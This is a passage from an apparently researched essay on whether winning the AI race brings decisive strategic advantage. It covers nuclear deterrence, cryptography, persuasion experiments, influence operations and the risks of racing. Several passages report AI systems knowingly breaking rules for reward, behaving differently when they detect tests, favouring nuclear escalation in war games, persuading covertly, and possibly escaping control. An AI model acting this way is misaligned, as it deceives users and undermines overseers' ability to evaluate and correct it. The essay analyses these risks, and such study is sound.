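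The defender could build missiles that change course unpredictably, or add decoys. It could also stop relying on missiles. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences. Fearon also suggests that a country could smuggle small nuclear bombs into its rival's cities in advance, since smugglers get huge quantities of drugs across borders. Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack its airfields.

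Pimpale replies that a lagging country might pay more for each new silo than the leader pays to defeat it. This is a good argument about silos but a less convincing one about smuggled bombs, which are probably cheap compared with searching every port and lorry. Some of these countermeasures would also make the world much more dangerous, as Fearon accepts.

### Attacking the command system

A cyberattack on the rival's command system would be the quickest way to disarm it, since it needs no new factories. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* considers whether superintelligence could disable a rival's command systems and outwit every defence. It cites a comparison with the Conquistadors' advantage over the Aztecs.

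The attacker would have to get into the system without being noticed and block launch orders to every surviving weapon at once. Fearon points out that the block would only be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the defender restored contact. A country can also prepare for losing contact. Britain's missile submarines, for example, carry sealed letters with instructions for their captains in case the government has been destroyed.

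The main defence is an air gap, which keeps a system physically disconnected from outside networks. Air gaps can fail. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010, reached machines that were not connected to the internet. But sabotaging one plant over many months is far easier than disabling a whole nuclear arsenal at a chosen minute.

For messages that must be sent by radio, Fearon suggests combining encryption with printed tables of random codes. If a code is truly random, the same length as the message, kept secret and used only once, no amount of intelligence can break it, because every message of that length is equally consistent with what the eavesdropper hears. Even Pimpale thinks it unlikely that anyone could hack early-warning systems outright, though AI might help an attacker confuse or delay them.

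### Weapons nobody has thought of

All these countermeasures are meant for weapons that people can already imagine, but a superintelligence might invent others. Fearon thinks it is impossible to plan sensibly if AI can do anything the laws of physics allow. He adds that racing for such powers would make little sense, because no country could trust even its own leaders with them.

Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. They suggest that people wondering whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them.

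This is a good reason not to rule out a disarming weapon, but it is little help in estimating how long one would take to build. Humans took far longer than six months to gain their advantage over gorillas, and gorillas had no way to retaliate against human cities. The leader would have to manufacture the new weapon, deploy it in secret and trust it to work the first time. The lead of one to three years on superintelligence that Aschenbrenner discusses would leave more time for this than the lead of about six months that American companies seem to have now.

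### The limits of genius and speed

Even a brilliant AI general might not win without disarming its rival. *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (Weisiger, 2025), an essay for the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, argues that war limits what even a perfect intelligence can do, partly because opponents learn to be unpredictable. The best rock-paper-scissors player, for example, wins only a third of the rounds against someone who chooses at random.

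Outwitting a strong opponent usually involves a gamble. Germany defeated France in 1940 by attacking through the Ardennes, but its army could have been cut off if French and British generals had understood the plan sooner. Weisiger says an AI might find the best gamble available, but it could still fail. It might also find the way through a well-prepared defence with the fewest losses and still lose a great many soldiers and machines.

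Faster decision-making has limits too. In Ukraine, each side has answered the other's drones with jamming and even netting. An AI that directed drone swarms faster than any human could would still lose drones constantly, so factories' capacity to replace them would limit what it could achieve. Weisiger also expects many of the benefits of speed to arrive well before AGI, when both sides may have them.

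These arguments work best when both sides have similar weapons. A superintelligence that designed better weapons could win more often without being any better at guessing the enemy's plans. Aschenbrenner's example of the Gulf War illustrates that kind of advantage, and Weisiger accepts that AI would widen the gap between the best militaries and those unprepared for modern war. But China and the United States both have advanced militaries and are adopting AI.

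Fearon thinks the first country to use AI well on the battlefield might take territory that its rival cares less about. He worries that China could use AI-guided missiles to disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. He guesses that defenders will benefit more once both sides have such systems, because attackers have to cross open ground. So the leader might have a period of military superiority in which it could win a limited war but not occupy a nuclear-armed rival.

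### What a lead gives an intelligence service

A lead in AI may already be useful to intelligence services. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described two attacks its researchers found with Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a method for signing digital messages, and the other worked against a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use.

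Later discoveries were more serious. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography, which uses newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. They aim to finish by mid-2027, several years earlier than planned.

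An intelligence service that learned of such a weakness first, and found a practical way to exploit it, could read messages that its rival thought were safe. It could also read old messages it had already copied, even if the rival had since improved its encryption. The US National Security Agency warns that adversaries are already storing encrypted data to decrypt later, as Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds: AI firms disclosed 'recent discoveries' on cryptography*.

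This advantage lasts until the target replaces its encryption, so it could outlast the AI lead that produced it. An American executive order gives federal agencies until 2035 to finish replacing theirs, with earlier deadlines for the most important systems. The new weaknesses don't affect the post-quantum standards that agencies are moving to, but those standards may have problems of their own. Separate research by Anthropic has lowered the company's long-term confidence in structured lattices, a type of mathematics that some of them use.

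However, there is no sign yet that anyone can use AI to read well-encrypted messages at will. The NSA and two other US agencies said in a joint statement that the discoveries were not an "immediate and widespread threat". Experts interviewed in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, though they spoke two days before the companies' announcement.

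Such weaknesses in encryption are also likely to be less useful against nuclear forces than against most other targets. The NSA has told operators of classified and military networks to remove several encryption methods, but Matishak and Martin note that none of these is approved for US national security systems. If China is equally careful, the weaknesses would expose its companies more than its missile forces. Even if the leader could read an order to those forces, blocking it would be much harder.

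A lead in hacking also helps most before the other side has repaired its systems. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), warns that AI able to carry out whole cyberattacks by itself could make such attacks far more useful in supporting an invasion. Defenders may not be able to afford to run the best AI across all their systems, while an attacker can concentrate on one. But AI also helps defenders. In an open letter in August 2026, AI laboratories and other companies predicted more frequent and more complicated attacks, but said that AI was also giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

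### Power short of war

CNAS's later report *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) assumes that AGI exists or is imminent and examines how it would affect the US-China rivalry. It concludes that AGI would not automatically bring dominance, because a country would have to use it for valuable tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives, and would sometimes fail.

The report describes five ways in which AGI could shift power:

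- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity
- more influence over the global information environment
- new military capabilities
- large-scale misalignment or loss of control
- political effects that follow from the other changes

The last two could easily weaken the country that built AGI first. CNAS also advises the United States to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China gets it first. That advice would be useless if the winner could disarm everyone else at once.

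A leader could use such advantages to coerce a rival by threatening harm unless it gives way on a particular matter. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told the podcast 80,000 Hours that nuclear deterrence does not rule this out. The leader might threaten to cut off chips or sabotage a power grid in a dispute over trade or a reef. But cyber threats are awkward to use, because a rival that learns which systems are vulnerable can start repairing them. And if the leader demanded something vital, such as a change of government, the rival could respond with a nuclear threat. Coercion therefore seems plausible on lesser matters, but much less plausible on those a country would risk nuclear war over.

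Pimpale thinks a country able to carry out a disarming strike would have enormous leverage even if it never used it, because it could credibly threaten to win almost any war. Weisiger doubts that even a nuclear monopoly would let a country get its way in everyday disputes, since nuclear powers have often struggled against countries without nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union blockaded Berlin in 1948, when only the United States had the bomb. Pimpale is probably right that a reliable way to disarm every rival would give a country more leverage than America's small arsenal did then. But on Pimpale's timetable, building that capability would take until the mid-2030s, and the rival would have to stay far behind in AI while the leader built thousands of satellites and interceptors overhead.

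## Would the winner control what people read and believe?

A country that couldn't disarm its rival might still try to win over the rival's population. Nuclear weapons are little use to a government whose own people have decided to give in. The leading AI could influence people in three main ways:

- by talking with them one at a time and changing their minds
- by flooding social media and news sites with articles, comments and images
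- through the assistants they already use to find information, if the leader owns those assistants

Researchers have tested conversation far more than the other two. It also produces the largest effects, but mostly among people paid to take part.

### Persuasion in conversation

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments so far, in which 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. Models told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved people's ratings by about 8 points. GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message it had written. A month later, between 36 and 42 percent of the effect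 of talking to GPT-4o remained.

The most effective instruction was to give people a lot of facts and evidence, which raised the average effect to 10.6 points. Instructions to tell stories or appeal to people's moral values worked less well. Each extra checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, but the models became less accurate as they made more claims. With the instruction to use facts, the share of the newer GPT-4o's claims that were accurate fell from 78 percent to 62 percent. The errors don't seem to have helped, because a model told to make things up was no more persuasive.

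Further training after a model's initial training (post-training) also made models more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 draft replies would persuade best, then sent that reply. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as OpenAI's August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Hackenburg's team estimates that a model combining everything that worked would move people by 16 points on average, and those who disagreed at the start by 26. Nearly 30 percent of its claims would be inaccurate.

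Personalisation added only 0.4 points on average, and never more than 1, which is evidence against the fear that AI will control people by adapting its message to each person's worries. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. But *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes the research on personalisation as conflicting, and the models in these experiments knew little about each person, much less than an assistant that had read their email for years would know.

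Lin and colleagues tested whether chatbots could sway voters during real elections, in experiments published in *Nature* in December 2025. More than 2,300 Americans took part two months before the 2024 presidential election (Waldron, 2026, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*). A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect of traditional advertisements in earlier elections. A chatbot arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, the chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points. About a third of the American effect remained a month later (Vargiu and Nai, 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*).

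Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) compared AI with campaign advertising in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. They tested seven models in two experiments with 19,145 people. In the first, conversations with AI raised support by 20 percentage points for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition, while a campaign video raised it by 13.5. The conversations were longer than the video, which lasted a minute at most, so the extra time may explain some of AI's advantage. Chen and colleagues also found that asking the models for facts made Claude and Grok more persuasive but GPT models less so.

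AI also outperforms people who are good at persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) offered people prizes of up to £1,000 to persuade better than AI. The debaters among them had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The table shows how far each group moved people's views in text conversations, and how much further AI moved them.

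| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's advantage (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after studying the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI's advantage came mainly from speed. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters.

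These effects had mostly faded when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

### Does a more capable model persuade more?

Persuasion seems to improve more slowly than AI's other abilities, which might make a short lead less dangerous. In the 2025 experiments, a model trained with ten times as much computing power was about 1.6 points more persuasive. On this trend, each further tenfold increase would add another 1.6 points, so a hundred times as much computing power would add 3.2. The fourteenfold gap in computing power between the Colossus 2 and Horinger data centres would add about 1.8 points.

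Post-training has produced faster but uneven gains. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o shifted people's views by 11.8 points, compared with 8.6 for the version released seven months earlier. Yet GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which were probably much larger, were less persuasive than the March version. Chen and colleagues also found Grok 4 the least persuasive of the models they tested, although its developer had reported impressive scores on expert-level questions.

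Adding more claims also has diminishing returns. Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 results are consistent with each doubling of the number of claims adding about the same amount of persuasion. AI already makes about 37 claims in a conversation. More intelligence might improve the choice of claims, but people's reading speed would still limit how many they can take in.

So a lead in AI has not yet brought a large lead in persuasion. A follower could also catch up by training an existing model to persuade, as the experiment with Llama suggests. But nobody has tested a superintelligence, which might find a method that works much better than giving people facts. Most of these experiments also measure how far people's views shift, but not how often the models use manipulative tactics, so they provide little evidence about what AI could do through threats, flattery or a long deception.

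### Flooding public channels

AI can write millions of posts, but they can't persuade people who never read them. The best public evidence on Chinese campaigns comes from OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), which describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts that the company banned.

One group probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. Its operators posed as Americans on X and posted comments and images that blamed data centres for higher electricity bills. The other group criticised American tariffs and technology policy, and one of its members called its accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform. OpenAI found no sign that either campaign had shifted public opinion. It put the tariff campaign in Category One of the Breakout Scale, which measures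 how far an operation spreads, because the campaign had stayed on one platform. Most of the campaign's posts got little or no visible response.

Russian and Iranian operators seem to have done better by getting other people to publish their material. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes a Russian group behind a supposed research centre in Latin America. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the centre's local employees wrote much of what it published, apparently without knowing who they were working for. The operators also used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents. Some of their claims spread far enough to draw official denials.

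According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), OpenAI put the Russian campaign in Category Five, the highest level it had given any operation it disrupted. But the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them using it to produce campaign material. AI may have saved them time, but it doesn't explain most of their reach.

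The Iranian group invented seven Western journalists and used their names on nearly 100 articles, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). It also used AI to write social media comments, which seem to have attracted little attention. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that in both operations, stories placed in established media reached more people than fake accounts did. The operators told their superiors that one story had prompted a response from a member of the European Parliament, though they had reason to exaggerate.

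A fake institution doesn't guarantee a large audience either. In August 2026, OpenAI described another Russian operation, built around a website with copied academic work and an index that rated countries' "sovereignty" in Russia's favour. The operation seems to have reached relatively few people.

OpenAI can examine only operations that use its models. It says Chinese planning for such campaigns emphasises Chinese open-weight models that operators run themselves, so the best Chinese operations may be ones it can't see. OpenAI also had a commercial interest in exposing the campaigns it found, since they attacked data centres and the company itself. However, it reported that almost nobody had responded to them, which a company trying to exaggerate the threat would be unlikely to do.

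A much more capable AI could write better posts and manage more fake accounts, but those posts would still compete for the same limited attention. Flooding people with them might do more to make people distrust everything than to make them believe any one thing. Simon, in *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy*, considers gradual loss of trust in institutions a bigger danger than AI deciding elections. Widespread distrust could weaken a rival country, but it would also make the people there harder for the winner to persuade.

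### Owning the assistant

The owner of a popular assistant already has an audience. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about unrelated subjects such as baseball and sinus treatments. People noticed at once, but a more careful owner might introduce its views only where they seemed natural.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this with 3,160 registered voters from three American states. They built their own assistant, let people use it for four weeks, and then secretly changed its instructions for some users. For the next eight weeks, the changed assistant argued against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the conversation gave it an opening. A separate group used an ordinary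 assistant for the same eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

The hidden persuasion moved people by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.49. In a vote on the policy, the estimated shift would have been 1 percentage point for hidden persuasion and 21 for the open conversation. The 1-point figure is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

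The effect was small partly because the subject rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the people with the slanted assistant had seen it mention basic income. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics so that the subject would come up more often, but 40 percent still never saw a mention. When the assistant did mention basic income, it wrote a median of 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

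More exposure didn't seem to strengthen the effect, however. The people whose usual topics offered the most openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those whose topics offered the fewest, but their views moved no further. Timing explains part of the gap between hidden and open persuasion, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while a hidden argument might have been weeks old. Among people who had an opening in the day before the final survey, hidden persuasion had about three times its usual effect, but this was still less than a third of the open conversation's effect.

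Users also became slightly more likely to think the assistant was biased, and less willing to keep using it or recommend it. A company that slanted its assistant more strongly would probably lose more users. Velez and colleagues note that outsiders could also detect a slant by asking an assistant the same questions over time and comparing its answers.

Slanted assistants have more influence when the user is already asking about the subject. Before the main experiment, Velez and colleagues paid the same participants to discuss social media with an assistant that either favoured it or gave both sides. The favourable version shifted views a little under half as much as the open conversation about basic income. Three weeks later, about 60 percent of that effect remained.

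Shopping may be easier to influence than politics. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports a persuasion rate of 41 percent for chatbots that promoted sponsored products while hiding the promotion, and about 61 percent for those that did not have to hide it. The chatbots persuaded people more by playing down the alternatives than by praising the sponsored product. An assistant could do the same with political candidates or news sources, but few people ask one to choose for them. According to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues, about 6 percent of American conversations with Claude during a week in September 2026 touched on politics, public policy or social issues, but only about one in 10,000 was a request for a voting recommendation.

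Yet more than a billion people use AI, so even small effects matter. A campaign must pay to reach each new audience, but the owner of an assistant can reach all of its users by changing one set of instructions. In an election with 100 million voters who all used the same assistant, a shift of 1 percentage point would be a million votes.

The owner could also keep influencing people for years. *Risks from AI persuasion* argues that AI could have a very large influence without being superhumanly persuasive, because people spend so much time with it. Friends and partners probably influence people's views far more than advertisements do. In the eight-week experiment, weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the effect grew over time. But people used that assistant mostly for everyday tasks, and a companion they had trusted for years might affect them differently.

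### From a paid trial to control of a population

A foreign government with a chatbot as persuasive as the one in the 2026 experiments would still need people to talk to it. If one voter in 20 did, the immediate effect of 12.9 points would average about 0.6 points across the whole electorate. That would fall to about 0.1 points by the time of the follow-up surveys, so the government would have to repeat the conversations or hold them just before a vote.

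People would also have to pay attention. The conversations in the 2026 experiments lasted a median of 14 minutes, and the participants were paid. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to have long, demanding political discussions with AI in ordinary life. Getting people's attention would probably be the hardest step for a foreign government, because it would often have to start the conversation.

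Distrust offers limited protection. The people in the election experiments knew they were talking to AI, and it still changed their views. In the 2026 experiments, people were barely more likely to feel that their partner had lied when more of its claims were false. However, participants had no reason to think that a hostile government was running the chatbot. A user who suspected that would probably be much harder to persuade.

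The experiments also had AI argue for only one side. In a real dispute, the other side would have AI too, and the leader's advantage would be the difference in persuasiveness between the two models. If the follower was six months behind, that difference might be only a few points, or nothing if the follower had trained its model better for persuasion. But Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a supplier controlling the assistants on both sides could tilt the contest by deciding which positions its models will argue for.

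Even with all these links in place, changing someone's opinion is much less than controlling them. In the election experiments, the effect was smaller in the American presidential race than in Canada or Poland, perhaps because Americans already had firm views about Trump. Most people probably hold even firmer views about living under a rival power. A more realistic danger is that persuasion tips a close election towards a candidate who favours the foreign power. The United States is more exposed to that than China, which has no competitive national elections.

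### A government's own public and its rival's

A government has far more control over what its own people read than a foreign persuader does. It can decide which assistants are legal, block foreign ones and censor competing sources, so that its own messages are widely seen and face little competition. OpenAI doesn't allow access from China, and the Chinese operators it banned had to disguise where they were. Even if an American company built the best assistant, it couldn't easily persuade the Chinese public with it unless Beijing gave permission. Washington could also ban a Chinese assistant.

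There is little public evidence on how well AI can persuade people in a censored country. The evidence on China is mostly about watching and silencing people. The "water army" operators also asked ChatGPT to assess the risk to public order from protests and school-bullying incidents. They wanted it to design a system to collect "harmful" posts from "key persons" and send warnings. In February 2026, OpenAI described a separate Chinese law enforcement effort to suppress dissent as "large-scale, resource-intensive and sustained", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026).

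A government that can find its critics and frighten everyone else into silence doesn't have to change the critics' minds. Aschenbrenner feared this kind of control from a dictator with superintelligence, but much of it doesn't require the best AI. A model six months behind the frontier can still read posts and flag the critical ones. A government could therefore lose the race and still use AI to control its own people more tightly.

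The leader might have more influence in countries that build neither frontier models nor assistants. If most people in such a country used one foreign assistant, its owner could reach them every day and change what the assistant told them before an election. An open-weight model would give its developer less control, because the developer can't adjust its slant after people download it. In either case, the influence would depend on how many people used the product, and the most capable product isn't always the most widely used.

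## Does racing make war and loss of control more likely?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that racing might leave a country worse off even if it could win and would gain a great deal by winning. Their argument rests only on the country's own interests, and for much of it they accept the main premises of the case for racing, including that AGI would bring a decisive strategic advantage. They define racing as acting mainly to get AGI before anyone else. A racing country refuses to slow its own developers and tries to slow its rival's.

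*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that the racing country could be overtaken, that it could provoke a war, and that people could lose control of the AI. The same two authors wrote it with Matthew Rendall, so the two papers are not independent.

### Being overtaken

At most one country can win the race, and it may not be the one that started it. If the United States speeds up its work on AGI and China responds by making AGI a national priority, the United States will face a faster rival than before.

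The rival could also steal the results, so a country that funds a crash programme may also advance its rival's work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale on which only the top level can withstand a determined operation by a powerful state. In 2025 they put AI companies at level two or three and thought no quick fix would get them to level four or five within a few months.

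They also question how much a narrow win is worth. If AI capability came in numbered levels, a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29.

The danger of being overtaken is a weak reason for restraint on its own, because supporters of racing can reply that a country is even more likely to be overtaken if it doesn't hurry. The danger counts against racing only if racing speeds up the rival at least as much as the racer. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum thought in 2025 that a real race to AGI had not begun. Governments were putting little money into frontier systems, researchers still moved between countries, and many frontier models were open-weight. Washington has tightened its restrictions since then, but the leading Chinese models are still open-weight, so it may still be possible to avoid a race.

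### How a race could start a war

A state that expects to lose its independence may attack while it still can. Katzke and Futerman think such an attack might begin with hacking or conventional strikes on data centres and chip factories, because the attacker could hope to keep the war limited. They cite a war game about an AI race in which the countries that fell behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

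Rendall and colleagues are less sure. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists, and it is hard to imagine either country fighting a nuclear power to stop research that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and they think a visible intelligence explosion could cause a similar crisis.

A war could also start by miscalculation. Governments can count missiles and aircraft, but tests of AI are imprecise, so both sides might believe they would win. One side might also have secretly hacked the other's forces, so the victim might enter a confrontation without knowing how weak it was. Taiwan makes the problem worse, because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and an AI race would raise the stakes of the existing dispute over its status.

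Racing would also encourage armed forces to let AI make decisions, since the side that decides more slowly might lose. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating nuclear launch decisions, and Rendall and colleagues think a nuclear power that was falling behind might be tempted to automate its own. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite 2024 tests by Rivera and colleagues in which language models showed worrying tendencies towards nuclear escalation.

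The evidence is thin because the models in those tests are long out of date and players in a war game don't bear the consequences of their choices. The argument about Taiwan is the most convincing because it needs the fewest assumptions. It would hold even if AGI turned out much less powerful than its builders hoped, as long as both governments believed it would be powerful.

### Losing control of the AI

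Racing leaves less time for safety research. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to learn from each generation of models before the next replaces it. Competition also shifts staff and computing power from safety to making models more capable.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe another, less obvious harm, which is that racing makes much AI safety research less useful even if nobody cuts its budget. They use a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which a developer has a safety range, the level of capability it can handle safely, and a capability frontier, the level it has reached. The developer is safe as long as the frontier stays within the range. Much safety research consists of tests that can show when the frontier is about to leave the range, but the results help only a developer that is able to stop.

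There is fairly good evidence that current AI can be hard to control. Rendall and colleagues cite investigations of the Hugging Face break-in as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules to get a reward. They add that frontier models can often detect when they are being tested and sometimes behave differently as a result. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, 40 percent saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043. But none of this evidence compares a world with a race to one without, so the claim that racing makes things worse is mostly an inference from the time lost to racing.

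A supporter of racing could reply that safety researchers need capable models to study, and that AI will soon do much of the safety research itself. If AI speeds up safety work as much as everything else, halving the calendar time might reduce safety only slightly. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept part of this. But the argument holds only if developers give safety a steady share of their AI labour, which is harder when a competitor is close behind.

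It also leaves out problems that better engineering can't solve. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five ways AI could cause a catastrophe:

- AI with the wrong goals takes over.
- Whoever controls an obedient AI misuses it.
- A country starts a war to stop its rival from getting AGI.
- One disruption follows another until society can't recover.
- People gradually hand power to AI systems, each of which does what its user wants.

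A technical method for making AI pursue its developers' goals would directly address only the first. The others require laws, treaties and institutions, and AI can't speed up lawmaking as much as it speeds up programming.

### How racing could defeat itself

Katzke and Futerman start from the racer's own belief that superintelligence would let its owner overpower a nuclear-armed state. If that is true, the rival has a very strong reason to stop the project, by force if necessary. A system that can defeat a great power's armed forces could also defeat its makers if they lost control of it.

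A decisive advantage requires a very rapid leap in capability. Such a leap would make loss of control more likely, because it would leave the least time to work out how to control the system.

Even a system that obeyed orders could harm the country that built it. The few officials or executives in charge of it would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreigners. That would make a coup much easier, so the United States could lose its democracy even if it beat China.

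Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war, and each undermines the case for racing:

1. China doesn't realise what superintelligence would mean. In that case it isn't racing, and the United States has no need to hurry.
2. The United States keeps its project secret. This is unlikely to work, because the project would need enormous data centres and a great deal of electricity.
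3. China believes it can win. The race must then be close, so the United States has no spare time for safety.

Theft creates a similar bind. If China can steal American research, it will keep up. If it can't, it has more reason to attack.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, another name for a coordination game. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too. The numbers are invented, but they show that if racing is dangerous enough, a country needs only a little trust in its rival for holding back to be the better choice.

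They also show how a frightened government could reach the opposite conclusion. Suppose Washington sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it doesn't build, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will, which it considers as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about survival would build. But if an agreement could bring the chance of China building it below 10 percent, that government should stop.

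### What a supporter of racing would have to deny

To escape this argument, a supporter of racing has to reject at least one of its premises.

The most promising assumption to reject is that winning would be decisive. The winner's advantage might be big enough to be worth hurrying for but too small for the rival to risk nuclear war over. The evidence on economic growth and nuclear deterrence makes an advantage of that size fairly plausible. However, the loser could then recover, so losing would be much less frightening and cutting safety to avoid it would be harder to justify. Katzke and Futerman accept that a country can seek a general lead in technology without racing to superintelligence.

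A supporter could also deny that China would attack. This is reasonable, given the doubts that Rendall and colleagues raise about preventive war, but the risks of loss of control and of a coup at home would remain.

Someone who favours racing because winning would be decisive must therefore believe that hurried developers will probably stay in control of a system that improves very quickly, and that its owners won't abuse it. Few prominent advocates of an American lead sound confident about this. Aschenbrenner and Dario Amodei both worry about losing control, and hope that a lead will leave time to deal with it.

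### Stopping a race by threatening sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang worry that officials will accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind a rival. They propose another solution, mutually assured AI malfunction (MAIM), named after the Cold War's mutually assured destruction.

Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state that sees a rival trying to build superintelligence acts to disable the project. It starts with covert sabotage, moves on to open cyberattacks if that fails, and bombs data centres as a last resort. If every government expects this, none has much reason to start such a project. Threatening a rival's project also costs far less than trying to outspend the rival.

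Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that this could last. Damaging a data centre doesn't undo the improvements in algorithms and chips that researchers all over the world keep making. As these accumulate, a developer will eventually be able to surpass today's frontier without a giant data centre that others could attack.

The threat of sabotage also becomes more dangerous as security improves. Cyberattacks have rarely done severe damage to a chosen target, even in wartime, and AI may help developers fix weaknesses faster than attackers can find them. Governments would then have only missiles left to threaten with, and one might destroy a building because it wrongly believed a rival was training a forbidden model there. The usual advice to protect model weights from theft could add to this danger, because the same protection would keep saboteurs out.

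Deterrence also requires both sides to know which actions would provoke a response. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, but it is much harder to say which new model counts as an attempt at superintelligence. A leader who didn't believe in the theory, or hadn't heard of it, might provoke a response without expecting one. Each side would also want AI that was good at fighting the other's AI, which could make power-seeking systems more likely.

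Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still don't reject deterrence. It might allow more time for safety work, and a race also carries a risk of nuclear war. They can't say whether that risk is greater than the risk from deterrence. They think deterrence deserves most attention if there is good evidence that a catastrophe or a rival's decisive advantage is close, which makes it more of an emergency measure than a lasting arrangement.

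### Has competition weakened safety work?

In the best-known example, OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team to find ways of controlling AI more capable than people, and promised it 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured. OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a report that it had broken the promise. They also give an example of OpenAI using the race with China to argue against regulation, though it concerns copyright rather than safety.

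Anthropic has felt the pressure to race too. In early 2025 it hurried to finish Claude 3.7 Sonnet while competitors rushed out their own models, although Amodei had in effect promised to slow down for safety when he helped found the company.

These examples don't prove that competition was the cause. A company can close a safety team because of an internal quarrel or a change in research plans, and we can't observe what OpenAI would have done without competitors.

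Other examples suggest the opposite. Anthropic let METR examine its internal data, and six American companies signed the White House accord on safety audits. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI both kept their methods for finding weaknesses in cryptography secret, although publishing them would have shown off their models.

But none of these steps required a company to delay its next model. Competition seems compatible with safety work that doesn't delay releases, but these examples give little reason to expect a company to give up months of progress while its competitors carried on.

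Much of this pressure also comes from other American companies, which would keep competing even if China dropped out. A US-China agreement wouldn't remove that pressure unless both governments also imposed limits at home. The US government could also reduce some of the danger on its own by putting all American developers under the same rules.

### Would a larger lead make the race safer?

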